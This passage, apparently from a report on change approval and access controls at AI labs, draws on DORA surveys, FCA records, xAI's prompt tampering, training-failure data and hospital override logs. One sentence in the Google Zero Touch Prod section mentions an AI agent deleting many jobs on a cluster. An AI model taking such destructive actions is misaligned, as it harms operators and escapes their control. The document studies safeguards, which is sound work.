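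Firms also want to avoid outages. In early March 2026, some of Amazon's customers could not check out, see prices or open their accounts, and more than 22,000 people reported problems (Rogelberg, 2026, *‘Proceed with caution’*). Amazon blamed a software deployment. Approval can help because a second engineer may notice a mistake that the first missed, and someone who sees every planned change can stop two teams from altering connected systems on the same night.

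In external approval, the most formal kind, a senior manager or a board outside the team signs off on the change. The engineer describes the change, its risks and how to undo it, and a change advisory board decides whether it can go ahead. If the board meets once a week, a change waits three and a half days on average before anyone considers it. Preparing the paperwork also takes time. Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking* quotes a manager at Morgan Stanley who said an engineer there counted 81 steps to get the approvals for a single line of code.

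In peer review, a colleague on the same team reads the changed lines before they enter the main copy of the code. The code repository can record who wrote and who approved each change, so peer review can also satisfy the rule on separation of duties.

Automated checks test new code and block it if a test fails, without needing a person for each change. DORA gives the example of a check that blocks any change that would push computing or storage costs above a set limit, even if a colleague has approved it. An AI lab could similarly stop a job that would use ten times its usual number of chips. But automated checks catch only the kinds of problem that somebody has thought to test for.

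### What the DORA surveys found

DORA asks people how their team delivers software. Its main measures are how often the team releases changes, its lead time (from committing code to running it in production), its time to restore service after a failure, and its change fail rate, which is the share of changes that cause a failure and need a fix. In 2019, DORA sorted the answers into four groups of similar teams:

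| | Elite | High | Medium | Low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of teams | 20% | 23% | 44% | 12% |
| Releases | Several a day | Daily to weekly | Weekly to monthly | Monthly to every six months |
| Lead time | Under a day | A day to a week | A week to a month | One to six months |
| Time to restore service | Under an hour | Under a day | Under a day | A week to a month |
| Change fail rate | 0–15% | 0–15% | 0–15% | 46–60% |

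Puppet Labs' *2014 State of DevOps Report* analysed more than 9,200 responses from 110 countries. It found that teams that needed external approval delivered changes more slowly, and that teams that relied on peer review performed better. External approval made no difference to the time needed to restore service and had a negligible effect on failed changes.

In *Accelerate* (2018), Forsgren, Humble and Kim combined the surveys from 2014 to 2017. They reported that external approval correlated with longer lead times, less frequent deployments and slower restoration of service, but not with change fail rate. The result for restore time differs from the one in 2014. They called external approval "worse than having no change approval process at all". Team Topologies and Octopus Deploy's *Change Advisory Boards Don't Work* both quote this line.

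In 2019, DORA added separate questions about heavyweight and clear approval processes. It defined a process as heavyweight if significant changes needed approval from a senior manager or an outside body such as a board. Respondents whose organisations had a heavyweight process were 2.6 times as likely to be low performers, and DORA found no evidence that such processes reduced the change fail rate.

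Few teams were low performers overall, so most teams with heavyweight approval were not low performers. If half of all teams had heavyweight approval, the ratio of 2.6 would mean that about 17% of those teams were low performers, compared with 7% of the rest.

A process counted as clear if people knew every step from submitting a change to getting it accepted, and were confident they could get through it in reasonable time. Respondents with a clear process were 1.8 times as likely to be in the elite group. DORA concluded that a firm can improve its performance just by explaining its existing process better, even if it keeps its approval board for now. If this also holds for AI labs, they could save some time without loosening any controls.

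### Why slow approval could cause bigger failures

DORA's explanation is that slow approval leads people to save up changes and release them together. A large release has more ways to fail, and each failure can affect more of the system.

A standard formula from inventory planning shows why saving up changes makes sense. Let K be the cost of getting one release approved, r the number of changes a team finishes each day, and h the cost of leaving a finished change unused for a day. If the team releases every T days, approval costs it K/T a day. Each change waits T/2 days on average, so waiting costs rhT/2 a day. The total is lowest when:

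**T = √(2K / (r × h))**

For example, suppose a team finishes five changes a day and loses $10 for each day that a change waits. If each approval costs $400 in staff time, the team should release 20 changes every four days. If each approval costs $25, it should release five changes every day. The formula applies if approving a large release costs no more than approving a small one, which is roughly true when most of the work is filling in forms and attending a meeting.

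If each change has an independent 2% chance of containing a fault, a release of five changes has a 10% chance of containing at least one, and a release of 20 has a 33% chance. The average number of faults per change is the same, but a fault is harder to find in the larger release because engineers have 20 changes to examine instead of five, and 190 pairs of changes that might interact instead of ten. If they undo the whole release, they also lose the good changes.

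Bundling causes a similar problem in research. A researcher who has to wait for approval before each training run may put five new ideas into one run. If the model improves, she won't know which idea helped, and one bad idea may hide the benefit of the other four.

By the same arithmetic, if each team counts a release as one change, the change fail rate can make a board look harmful even when it halves the number of faults. Suppose the team with 20 changes per release has a board that catches half of all faults, while the team with five has no board. Out of every 100 changes, the first team lets one fault through and the second lets two through. But 18% of the first team's releases contain a fault, compared with 10% of the second team's, because each of the first team's releases contains four times as many changes.

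DORA reported in 2019 that its data supported the link from more approvals to larger batches and higher change fail rates. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier finding that external approval did not correlate with the change fail rate. Boards may catch some faults while larger batches cause others, so that the two effects roughly cancel out.

### How much the surveys can prove

External approval almost certainly slows delivery, because the wait for approval is part of the lead time. It is less certain that external approval fails to prevent outages.

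Firms may introduce approval boards because their software delivery is already going badly. DORA observes that organisations often respond to failed releases by adding approvals. Suppose boards have no effect, but 35% of low-performing teams get one after a bad outage, compared with 15% of other teams. Teams with boards would then be about 2.6 times as likely as teams without them to be low performers, which is the ratio DORA reported. DORA doesn't follow the same teams over time, so its survey can't show whether the board or the poor performance came first.

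Company size could also explain part of the link between change approvals and delivery performance. DORA found that companies with more than 5,000 employees performed worse than smaller ones, and attributed this partly to heavyweight processes and software whose parts depend closely on one another. A large company may have both an approval board and slow delivery because its systems are old and tangled. The statistical evidence for the link is also relatively weak. In DORA's 2019 model, it was significant only at the 5% level, while most of the links were significant at the 0.1% level.

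DORA's survey relies on people's own estimates. Toby Weston, an engineer at Deutsche Bank who helped run the survey there, told Team Topologies that experienced teams might rate themselves more critically, while less mature ones might overestimate their abilities. Someone frustrated by an approval board could also answer the other questions more negatively, which would make the board look worse than it is.

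DORA recruited respondents through email lists and social media, and asked them to pass the survey on. It acknowledged that the sample was probably limited to organisations that already knew about DevOps. Almost 1,000 people took part in 2019, and DORA reported a 3% margin of error. That figure assumes a random sample, so it doesn't account for bias from who chose to respond.

The 2014 finding that approval had almost no effect on failed changes is particularly weak evidence against boards. In that survey, the change fail rate wasn't strongly correlated with any practice, including automated testing. *A history of DORA's software delivery metrics* (Harvey, 2026) confirms that the researchers left the change fail rate out of their overall measure of performance that year because it didn't fit with the other three measures. It may have been too noisy to show whether anything prevented failures.

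DORA has since improved its measures. Until 2023, its measure of recovery time covered every kind of outage, including data centre failures that reviewing software changes could not have prevented. The measure now covers only recovery from failed deployments. In 2024, DORA also began measuring the share of deployments that were unplanned and made to fix bugs. These measures would allow a fairer test of external approval, but DORA's current guidance still relies on the 2019 results.

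Some of the people who publicise these findings also sell alternatives to boards. Puppet Labs sold automation software, and one of the contributors to Team Topologies' article runs a company that sells tools for tracking changes. Puppet's later *2020 State of DevOps Report* (2020) also found that less rigid and less manual approval was associated with more effective change management. These commercial interests are a reason to want evidence from elsewhere, though they don't make the findings wrong. A large firm could provide some by exempting a randomly chosen half of its teams from board approval for a year and comparing how many faults reached users from each half.

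### What UK financial firms' records show

In February 2021, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in the UK, published *Implementing Technology Change*. It used the firms' own records to analyse more than a million changes they made to their live systems in 2019. The FCA also sent out questionnaires and held workshops, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2021).

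Simmons & Simmons' *FCA publishes multi-firm review on implementing technology change* (2021) reports that 98.4% of technology changes caused no incident. But failed changes were the root cause of 7.4% of all incidents that affected customers, and of 24% of the incidents that firms classed as high severity.

Change advisory boards approved more than 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and at some firms they rejected none all year. The FCA questioned whether the boards worked as a safeguard. It suggested that they might do more to keep changes from interfering with each other than to check whether each change was sound. Most firms told the FCA they were confident they could assess risky changes. The law firm Osborne Clarke says these answers were probably too positive, since the FCA's wider findings did not support them.

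A board that approves most changes may still be useful. Engineers may test more carefully because they know they will have to answer questions, and may withdraw weak proposals before the meeting. A board that rejects 8% of changes could also prevent many incidents if those were the worst 8%. A board that never rejects anything is harder to defend. If 3% of major changes cause incidents, a board that reviews 1,000 major changes and approves them all lets through about 30 that cause incidents. It can still be useful if it improves the schedule or gets people to prepare better, but a shared calendar and a checklist might do that with less effort.

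The records also contain evidence for formal oversight. Firms whose governance arrangements were more than a year old had a lower proportion of incidents from changes than firms with newer ones. The FCA also reported in its summary that changes were more successful at firms with strong governance and risk management. Governance covers much more than a board, including who is responsible for a system and how the firm assesses risk, so a firm could drop its weekly meeting and keep the rest.

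The FCA's findings agree with DORA's on the size and frequency of releases. Firms that released small changes often had fewer problems, while heavy reliance on manual review contributed to failures. Among firms that released changes at least once a week, 78% had mostly or fully automated the process. But most firms changed their core systems only between once a month and once a quarter, according to Morgan Lewis (2021). That would put them in or near DORA's lowest group for release frequency.

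Old technology may explain part of this pattern. The FCA linked heavy reliance on it to more failed changes, and a firm with old systems will also find it harder to release changes every day. The Full FX's *FCA Highlights Risks of Technological Change* gives an average of 35,000 changes per firm, so a million changes would come from only about 30 firms. The data are enough to compare types of change but not to separate the effects of boards, old systems and management.

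Incident rates are also hard to compare across types of change. Major changes were about twice as likely to cause an incident as standard ones, even though boards reviewed them, and the FCA attributed this to their complexity. Emergency changes, which firms usually rush through a shorter approval, were slightly less likely to cause an incident than normal ones. This is only weak evidence that full approval adds nothing. The FCA pointed out that an incident is often already open when someone makes an emergency change, so a failed fix may not get recorded as a new incident. People may also take more care during an emergency.

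The FCA's records are better evidence than survey answers, but they don't show what would have happened without the boards. Together with DORA's surveys, they make a good case for small, frequent, well-tested changes and only a moderate case against boards.

### How long peer review takes

Peer review also makes people wait, but usually for much less time. In *Modern Code Review: A Case Study at Google*, Sadowski and colleagues (2018) analysed nine million reviewed changes and found that the median time for the whole review was under four hours. Developers typically waited less than an hour for first comments on small changes and about five hours on very large ones.

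By comparison, the average wait for a weekly board is three and a half days, or 84 hours, which is more than 20 times as long. The ratio is rough because a few very slow reviews can raise an average without affecting the median. Google also has its own review software and a long tradition of small changes, so a company that introduces peer review shouldn't expect the same speed immediately.

A review, like a wait for access, delays work the most when the next task depends on it. An engineer who makes three changes in sequence, each with a four-hour review, waits 12 hours, or a day and a half of working time. She could build the second change on the unapproved first one, but she may have to redo both if the reviewer objects.

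DORA advises companies to measure how long changes wait for approval from outside bodies and from local reviewers, and to compare low-risk changes with high-risk ones. An AI lab probably already has the records to do this, because peer review software normally logs when someone asks for a review and when the reviewer approves.

### The review process that xAI's staff got around

A review rule protects a system only if people can't bypass it. In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, started making controversial claims to users about "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt, the instructions a chatbot receives before each conversation. xAI already had a review process for prompt changes, but someone had bypassed it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025).

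xAI promised extra checks so that employees "can't modify the prompt without review", Newsday reported. It also began publishing the prompts so that outsiders could comment on them, and said it would set up a team to watch around the clock for problems that its automated systems missed.

xAI had also blamed an unapproved change about three months earlier, in February 2025, after Grok briefly censored sources that accused Musk and President Trump of spreading misinformation. A company co-founder said an employee had made the change, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*.

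An enforced review of prompt changes would take xAI little time. A change may be only a few lines long, so a colleague can read it in minutes. Even if xAI changed its prompts ten times a week and each review took 15 minutes, reviewers would spend two and a half hours a week on them. The reviews are worth the time because a faulty prompt affects every conversation at once. Engineers would still need a fast way to undo a bad prompt at night, but restoring a version that a colleague had already approved needn't require a new review.

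These incidents are better evidence about insiders than DORA's surveys, because they involved deliberate changes that someone should have stopped. However, the public account comes from xAI, which had an interest in blaming an individual, and it doesn't show how the person got around the review.

### More code than people can read

Peer review takes little time partly because people write code slowly. AI coding tools have sped up the writing. In February 2026, Alphabet's finance chief said that agents wrote about half of the company's code, according to The Stack.

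If ten engineers each finish five changes a week and each review takes half an hour, the team spends 25 hours a week on reviews, or about 6% of its working time. If AI tools triple the number of changes, reviews take 75 hours, or 19%. At ten times the original number, they take 250 hours, or 63%. Once reviewers have little spare time, waits will grow even faster than the workload.

The team could cap review time at 25 hours. Each change would then get ten minutes if output tripled, and three minutes if it rose tenfold. With three minutes per change, reviewers would at some point just click "approve", making peer review as much a formality as a board that never rejects anything.

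The number of changes may also rise faster than the amount of useful work. In *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*, an October 2026 memo to Amazon's software engineers, Terkowitz (2026) admitted that the company had sometimes tracked AI adoption by counting code changes and reviews. Terkowitz called such measures "deeply flawed" because they are disconnected from what matters, though Amazon has found that they currently correlate well with useful results. If managers reward engineers for the number of changes, engineers have a reason to make more, which reviewers then have to read.

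Amazon is also the best-known case of a company reportedly tightening approval because of AI-written code, but the reports conflict. In March 2026, the Financial Times reported that senior engineers would have to sign off on AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. Amazon told Rogelberg that it had no such requirement, and said in its own statement that reports of new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools were false. It added that only one of the recent incidents had involved an AI tool, which gave an engineer inaccurate advice based on an outdated internal wiki, and that none had involved AI-written code.

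According to Fortune (2026), the Financial Times also reported that an internal document had originally named AI-assisted changes as a factor in a series of incidents, and that someone deleted that reference before the meeting. This suggests that at least some people at Amazon suspected a link. It doesn't show that they were right, or that the sign-off rule ever took effect.

The evidence for broader controls is somewhat better. NDTV relayed a Business Insider report, based on internal documents, that Amazon was starting a 90-day "code safety reset" on about 335 of its most important systems. Dave Treadwell, the executive in charge, wrote that the temporary measures would add "controlled friction" to changes in the most important parts of the shopping site. The report is compatible with Amazon's denial if the measures applied to all changes on those systems, whether or not an engineer had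 used AI.

Amazon itself confirmed a different rule at Amazon Web Services, its cloud business. It introduced "mandatory peer review for production access" there after a disruption to a single service. The Stack pointed out that Amazon didn't say who counted as a peer or whether the rule covered access for AI agents.

An engineer who tells an agent what code to write shouldn't count as the peer who reviews it. The record would list a separate author and approver, but one person would have controlled the whole process, and a dishonest engineer could ask for a hidden flaw and approve it. Separation of duties requires a second person to approve the change, so the engineer's own check doesn't reduce the number of reviews the team needs. AI reviewers could do some of the reading, but a lab would have to make sure that the engineer couldn't control the reviewer as well.

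### Training runs and deliberate harm

DORA recommends finding and fixing errors quickly after a change, instead of holding every change for formal review. This works well for a website, because engineers can notice a fault within minutes and restore the previous version. A fault in a training run may go unnoticed for much longer, and restoring an earlier checkpoint doesn't recover the lost computing time.

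Suppose a run uses 10,000 chips that cost $2 an hour each, or $480,000 a day. A fault found after ten days wastes $4.8 million. Having two more engineers check the code for a day before the run would cost $4,000 if the chips were doing other work that day. The review would pay for itself if the engineers caught one such fault in 1,200 runs. If the chips sat idle, the review would cost $484,000, and the engineers would have to catch one in about ten runs. Advance review therefore makes more sense for a large training run than for most website changes, but the lab should do it before reserving the chips.

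We can also learn very little about theft and sabotage from the evidence on outages. If an engineer adds code that secretly copies checkpoints to an outside server and the system keeps running normally, the change counts as a success under DORA's measures. Such attacks are rare, so a survey of 1,000 people would probably miss any effect that approval had on them. A second reviewer may be worth having for security even if she never prevents an outage.

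A board may be no better than a colleague at stopping a malicious insider. Board members mostly see the author's description of a change, and a malicious insider would write one that sounds harmless. DORA warns that people so far removed from a change might not understand its implications. A colleague reads the code and is more likely to notice a line that doesn't belong. A bad line is much easier to hide among 2,000 lines than among 20, so security is another reason to keep changes small.

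Colleagues on a small team trust each other and may approve a friend's work after a quick look, while a reviewer from another team has less reason to be lenient. For code that handles model weights, a lab may want the kind of outside approval that DORA advises against for ordinary changes. DORA also advises against treating all changes equally, and requiring outside approval only for this code would keep the average delay small. If 2% of a lab's changes affected such code and waited 84 hours for outside approval, while the rest waited four hours for a colleague, the average wait would be 5.6 hours.

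## Debugging and incident response with limited access

An engineer who wants to release a change can usually do other work while she waits for approval, but when a training run or a public service has stopped, every minute of waiting prolongs the outage. She also can't ask for the right permissions in advance, because she doesn't yet know which system is at fault. The surveys behind DORA's work conflict on whether external approval slows the restoration of service, so records of particular failures are more useful here.

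Suppose a run on 10,000 chips stops, and the fault is equally likely to be in any of six systems, such as the storage, the network or the training code. The engineer on call has access to two of them and waits 30 minutes for access to each of the others. If she checks her own two first and then asks for the others one at a time, she waits an average of 50 minutes. At $2 an hour per chip, the idle chips cost about $16,700. If she instead asks for all four at once after checking her own, her average wait drops to 20 minutes, but she also gets access to three systems that have no fault, which least privilege is meant to prevent.

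Faults that look the same can need fixing by different teams. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) classifies a month of incidents in the company's training jobs on more than 2,000 GPUs. In 62 cases, a program crashed because it tried to use memory it wasn't allowed to access. The engineers' own code or settings caused 41 of these crashes, and the infrastructure caused 21. Another 26 jobs froze, 21 of them because of the infrastructure. An engineer who could inspect only the code, or only the machines, would often have found nothing wrong.

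A 40-hour working week covers 24% of the week, so about three-quarters of random failures happen when most approvers are off work.

### Llama 3's 419 interruptions

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes in detail the failures that occurred while Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model. In 54 days of pretraining on about 16,000 GPUs, the job stopped 466 times. Meta's staff or maintenance software caused 47 of these stops on purpose, for example to update the machines or change the dataset. The other 419 were unexpected, and Meta traced about 78% of them to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. The GPUs work in step, so a single broken one can force the whole job to restart.

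Software handled nearly all of this, and staff had to intervene significantly only three times. The table shows what would have happened if a person had needed to approve access after each failure, again assuming each chip costs $2 an hour.

| Approval rule | Approvals | Training time lost | Cost of idle chips |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Every unexpected interruption, 10-minute wait | 419 | 70 hours (5.4% of the period) | $2.2 million |
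| Every unexpected interruption, 10 minutes by day and two hours for eight hours at night | 419 | 326 hours (25%) | $10.4 million |
| Only the three that needed people, 10-minute wait | 3 | 30 minutes (0.04%) | $16,000 |

The figures in the first two rows may be somewhat too high, because part of each wait could overlap with the time needed to find the fault. But Meta lost less than 10% of the period, or under 130 hours, so another 70 hours would have increased its losses by more than half. The approvers would also have received nearly eight requests a day, two or three of them at night. People who get that many nearly identical requests will probably start approving them without checking them.

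Automated recovery therefore removes most of the need for people to access a running job, and so most of the delay that restricting their access would cause. Meta didn't define "significant" intervention, so its staff may have taken many smaller actions that it didn't count, but even 30 of these would have added only five hours of approval waits.

A lab without this software loses much more time to failures. After each error in the training of the Salamandra models, someone had to submit a new job by hand, according to the *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025). Once the cluster was open to other users, the new job also had to queue until enough machines were free. If a run fails at a random time on a working day and staff restart it only between nine and five, it sits idle for an average of more than five hours. The report notes that the cluster's scheduling software can start a replacement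 job automatically, so even a small team can avoid much of this delay.

### Larger clusters and newer failures

Automation matters more as clusters grow, because failures become more frequent. According to *TrainMover* (2024), Meta's jobs on 1,024 GPUs failed every 7.9 hours on average, and the Llama 3 run failed every 2.7 hours. *Role-Based Fault Tolerance System for LLM RL Post-Training* (2025) puts the rate for a cluster of 100,000 GPUs at more than 3,000 interruptions a week.

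That number is probably too high. It comes from a rate of 30 interruptions per thousand machines a week, but a machine often holds eight GPUs, so 100,000 GPUs would need only 12,500 machines, with about 375 interruptions a week. Llama 3's failure rate per GPU gives a similar result, about 330. At 375 a week, a ten-minute approval for each would still take 62 hours, or 37% of the week.

ByteDance's records are newer than Meta's and cover far more jobs. Wan and colleagues counted about 55,000 incidents in three months across 778,135 training jobs. Around 72% were failures with a clear sign, such as an error message, and the company's recovery system, ByteRobust, usually dealt with these quickly. In tests based on two large production jobs, it restarted training an average of 93 seconds after locating the source of a GPU software error. Waiting ten minutes for approval would have made this recovery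 take more than seven times as long. ByteDance kept one job on 9,600 GPUs productive for up to 97% of a three-month run.

When a job freezes, ByteRobust saves time partly by not looking for the exact cause. It compares what the machines are doing, picks out a suspicious group and replaces all of it. In the 9,600-GPU job, such a group had eight machines, and usually only one or two were faulty. Engineers can then examine the removed machines while training continues. This also helps with access control, because waiting for permission to inspect a machine does little harm once the job no longer depends on that machine.

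In about 17% of ByteDance's incidents, staff stopped the job themselves to change the code or the data. These changes need human judgement, and a lab may well want a second person to approve them, but the run can continue during the wait. ByteRobust can also hold a change back until the next failure, when the job has to restart anyway. If a change would make training 5% faster and approval takes a day, the lab loses the equivalent of 1.2 hours of training, compared with 24 hours if the run were stopped while waiting.

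The remaining 11% of incidents gave no clear sign of their cause. A job froze, slowed down or started to produce invalid numbers. Engineers once needed more than an hour and a half to diagnose a freeze by hand. In another case, it took over eight hours of testing to find GPUs that were silently making calculation errors. Fast access matters most in these cases because an engineer may have to look at several layers of the system before finding anything.

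She may not need the weights to do this. When Meta trained Llama 3, its software continuously recorded the communication between GPUs, and engineers could turn on more detailed recording without releasing new code or restarting the job. A lab could give everyone on call standing access to such records and to a restart command, and require approval only for raw values from inside the model. The records can reveal research secrets, such as the model's size or how the lab divides it between chips, but they are much less useful to a thief than a checkpoint.

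### How Facebook locked itself out

On October 4, 2021, Facebook, WhatsApp and Instagram went offline for more than six hours, according to the Uptime Institute. Facebook (2021) explained the failure in an engineering post the next day.

During routine maintenance, someone issued a command that was supposed to measure the spare capacity of the network between Facebook's data centres, but it disconnected all of them. A bug in the tool that checked such commands had let this one through. The company's name servers, which other computers use to find Facebook, lost contact with the data centres and therefore withdrew their own addresses from the internet.

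During Facebook's October 2021 outage, engineers couldn't log in remotely because both the normal network and the separate emergency network were down. Many of the internal tools they would have used to investigate also depended on the name servers. Employees also lost email and internal messaging, and their badges stopped opening office doors, according to Snopes' *What Caused the October 2021 Facebook Outage?* (2021).

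Facebook had to send engineers to the data centres. The buildings are hard to enter, and the equipment is designed to be hard to modify, even for someone standing next to it. The engineers needed extra time to activate the secure procedures that let them enter and work on the servers. They could confirm the cause and reconnect the network only after that.

Facebook acknowledged that its protection against intruders had slowed the recovery. Its post still says "I believe a tradeoff like this is worth it", on the grounds that the company gets much better security every day in exchange for a slower recovery from an event that should be rare.

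This is plausible, but Facebook didn't publish how much of the outage was due to the security measures. Suppose they added two hours, an hour offline costs $15 million, and such an outage happens once in ten years. The delay then costs an average of $3 million a year. If a serious break-in would cost $1 billion, the measures only have to reduce the yearly probability of one by 0.3 percentage points to offset that. The reduction would have to be much larger for a company that has to send people through the same physical security every month.

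During the outage, Facebook's emergency route also failed together with the system it was meant to repair, a problem the company could have reduced without weakening its security. An AI lab would have the same problem if its approval service ran on the cluster that had failed, or if staff could reach approvers only through a chat program on the same network. Regular drills can expose such dependencies. Facebook's drills, which took a whole data centre or region offline, helped its engineers restart everything safely once the network was back, but the company had never simulated losing the whole network.

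### Google's checked tools

Google has tried to stop people from changing live systems directly. *Zero Touch Prod* (Czapiński and Wolafka, 2019), a conference talk by two Google engineers, describes a rule that every change must be made by an automated system, checked by software first, or made by a person using a logged emergency override.

The talk begins with the kinds of accident the rule should prevent. An engineer trying to shut down a service in a cluster that has no users mistypes the cluster's name. Another writes a quick script to delete old data from a few servers, but a bug makes it delete data from all of them. The same permissions would also let a malicious engineer, or someone who had stolen an engineer's login, do this on purpose.

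Czapiński and Wolafka calculate outage risk with the same arithmetic as the earlier example about people who can copy the weights. If each engineer has a 0.1% chance of causing a major outage, a team of 14 has a 1.4% chance of at least one. Across 100 services with separate teams of that size, or 1,400 engineers, the chance is more than 75%.

Under Zero Touch Production, an engineer sends a command to an intermediate program, which Google calls a safe proxy. The proxy checks whether she is allowed to run it, records who did what and why, and limits how much she can change at once. For sensitive commands, it also notifies people who can approve and waits for one of them to do so before it runs the command. A separate safety check can block the shutdown of a service that still has users. Limiting the rate of changes might have reduced the damage when an AI agent at Anthropic deleted many jobs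 on a cluster.

The designers planned for failures in these tools. If the approval service is down, an engineer can contact the team that runs it, or proceed without approval and give a reason. Bypassing approval should normally alert the security team. If the proxy can't reach the system that stores its logs, it can keep them locally for a while. If the proxy is down, the engineer can get temporary direct access to the service. Each fallback gives up some protection but still lets the engineer do the repair, whereas Facebook's engineers had no such fallback that worked remotely.

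Google read a sample of its own outage reports and extrapolated to the rest. It estimated that the system could have prevented about 13% of the outages Google counted as relevant, or made them less severe. The company expected the savings to be significantly larger than the cost of introducing the system.

The estimate comes from engineers who were promoting the system, and it is easier to see in hindsight that a check would have caught a mistake. It also appears to leave out any time that the new tools add to other repairs. For example, if the system prevents 13 of 100 hour-long outages, it saves 780 minutes, but making each of the other 87 outages nine minutes longer would cancel that saving. The delay is probably shorter with fast tools and working fallbacks, but Google's talk gives no measurements.

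Google's documentation for cloud customers still describes automation, safe proxies and audited emergency access as the goal for maintaining its live services. AI training is a harder case because researchers change their code much more often than a mature service needs maintenance. But restarting a job, replacing a machine and returning to an earlier version of the code work the same way each time, so a lab can build checked tools for them. Those tools then have powerful permissions, so the lab has to control who can change them.

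### Emergency access in hospitals

In hospitals, many people have been able to override access controls for years. Most systems that protect lives or dangerous equipment refuse access when in doubt, but patient record systems usually allow it, because a doctor without the right information may harm a patient.

*In Search of Autonomy* gives an example of the danger from one hospital, where radiographers injected patients with a liquid that makes blood vessels visible on a scan. The liquid can react with cancer drugs if a patient has taken them too recently. Privacy rules kept the radiographers from seeing patients' records, so they asked patients when they had last taken the drugs, which didn't work when a patient was unconscious.

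The usual way to give staff the extra access they need during an incident is an emergency override. *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems* (Rostad and Edsberg, 2006) examined the access logs of a hospital record system and found that staff used overrides too often and too widely for them to count as exceptions.

Later figures from Norway separate routine overrides from emergency ones. *Tilgangsstyring av elektronisk pasientjournal* (Hystad, 2014), a master's thesis on access to patient records, reports Rostad's 2009 count for eight hospitals. In one month, staff used the routine override 54,096 times, or in 17% of all record openings, and the emergency override 67 times, or about once in every 4,700 openings.

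Hystad also obtained logs from Sørlandet Hospital for August and September 2013. The hospital's system had a routine override, where users picked a reason from a list, and an emergency override, where they had to type an explanation. Staff overrode the controls 33,577 times, and used the emergency override for only 180 of these.

| Stated reason | Uses in two months | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| Internal checks and quality assurance | 10,031 | 30% |
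| Enquiry from someone treating the patient | 6,733 | 20% |
| Follow-up work | 4,844 | 14% |
| Documents for public bodies, lawyers or insurers | 4,375 | 13% |
| Enquiry from the patient | 3,091 | 9% |
| Emergency | 180 | 0.5% |
| All other reasons | 4,323 | 13% |

Most of this is ordinary office work. The hospital's 588 secretaries used an override about 20 times each in the two months, compared with fewer than eight times for senior doctors. The normal permissions mainly covered people involved in a patient's current treatment, so they didn't suit someone answering an insurer's letter months later. The staff had too little access, and the override hid the problem by letting them carry on working.

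The stated reasons aren't fully reliable, because users could pick the wrong one or find none that fitted. In an earlier study at Oslo's Rikshospitalet, which Hystad cites, a third of the most frequent users of the override didn't consciously choose a reason. The counts also miss access that staff got by sharing passwords. Still, Rostad and Edsberg found the informative reasons a useful guide to which normal permissions were missing.

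Better permissions may not remove the problem completely. *Access Control in Heterogenous Health Care Systems*, a simulation study, predicted that hospitals would save staff considerable time by basing access on decisions about a patient's treatment as well as job roles. Sørlandet made this change about nine months before Hystad's data begin, but its staff still needed nearly 17,000 overrides a month. Without figures from before then, it isn't clear how much the change helped.

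### The cost of checking the log

Overrides take little time for the staff who need access. If each of the 33,577 overrides took 20 seconds, the total was 187 hours over two months, or less than two minutes per user. A ten-minute approval for each would have taken 5,600 hours. However, somebody has to check the log after an override.

Checking every override at Sørlandet, at five minutes per entry, would have occupied about eight people full-time, while checking only the 180 emergencies would have taken 15 hours. Routine use therefore makes the override less safe, because a suspicious entry is hard to find among thousands of harmless ones. The simulation study similarly found that checking even a few per cent of the entries would be a very large job at a big hospital.

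Software can do some of the checking. In a pilot in Oslo that Hystad describes, a program searched 7.3 million record openings for unusual patterns. It gave 150 of them a particularly high score, and managers followed up 29. The program probably missed a lot, because between 13.6% and 17.6% of staff in two Norwegian surveys admitted to reading confidential information without a professional reason. *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice* (Yeng, Nweke and colleagues, 2021) reports much better results from some methods, but only on simulated logs.

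Logging can also deter people from legitimate access. In one of the surveys, 14.7% of staff agreed at least slightly that the thought of the log had stopped them from reading something they should have read for their work. An on-call engineer might similarly hesitate to use an emergency override if she expects to have to defend it to the security team.

A lab can learn from its own override log in the way Rostad and Edsberg suggest. Google's engineers recommend counting how often people use emergency procedures when there is no emergency. If engineers keep overriding the same restriction to read the same logs, the lab should probably add that access to their normal permissions. The few overrides that remain will be easier to check.

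Even a well-checked log is not enough to protect model weights, because a thief can copy the file before anyone reads the entry. Hospitals accept this risk to protect patients, but a stopped training run mostly costs money. A lab could let one engineer use the emergency override to restart jobs and inspect machines, but require a second person's approval before anyone copies weights. Czapiński and Wolafka assume that two engineers are on call for a service at any time. If a lab's training team also had two engineers on call, the second could approve the first one's request within minutes, even at night.

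## How staff work around access controls

Norwegian hospital systems at least record each override. Where a system offers no override, people who can't wait for access often use a workaround, such as borrowing a colleague's login. A workaround avoids a control in order to get work done, usually without intent to harm. Workarounds make it harder to measure how much a control hinders work, because someone who borrows a login isn't recorded as having waited.

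### The compliance budget

The idea of a compliance budget may explain why some NIST employees gave up optional work. It comes from *The Compliance Budget* (Beautement, Sasse and Wonham, 2008), a small interview study that asked 17 employees of two large commercial organisations why they did or didn't follow security policies. Their answers depended mainly on the drawbacks and benefits they expected for themselves, and on what they thought the organisation would gain or lose. *The Compliance Budget* argues that an organisation should manage its staff's limited willingness to comply like any other budget. People follow the rules until the accumulated effort outweighs the benefit they see, then start looking for ways around them.

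Sasse's later talk, *Designing for the Human Element in Security*, lists what employees count as effort: physical and mental work, delays to their main task and the trouble of restarting it. The effort they perceive matters more than the time that could be measured. Sasse's examples include spending 30 minutes a day logging in and two hours a month updating passwords, which together would take more than 12 hours a month.

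Because the effort adds up across tasks, a new rule can lead staff to work around an old one. Suppose a researcher will accept 20 minutes of security work a day and the existing rules take 18. The lab then adds a login that takes another five minutes. She may follow the new rule but save time by keeping her own copy of a restricted dataset instead of requesting access each week. If the old rule did more for security than the new one, the lab is now less secure.

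Seventeen interviews can't show how large the budget is, and it probably varies a lot between people. The idea is more useful as a warning to consider together all the controls a person faces.

### Shadow security

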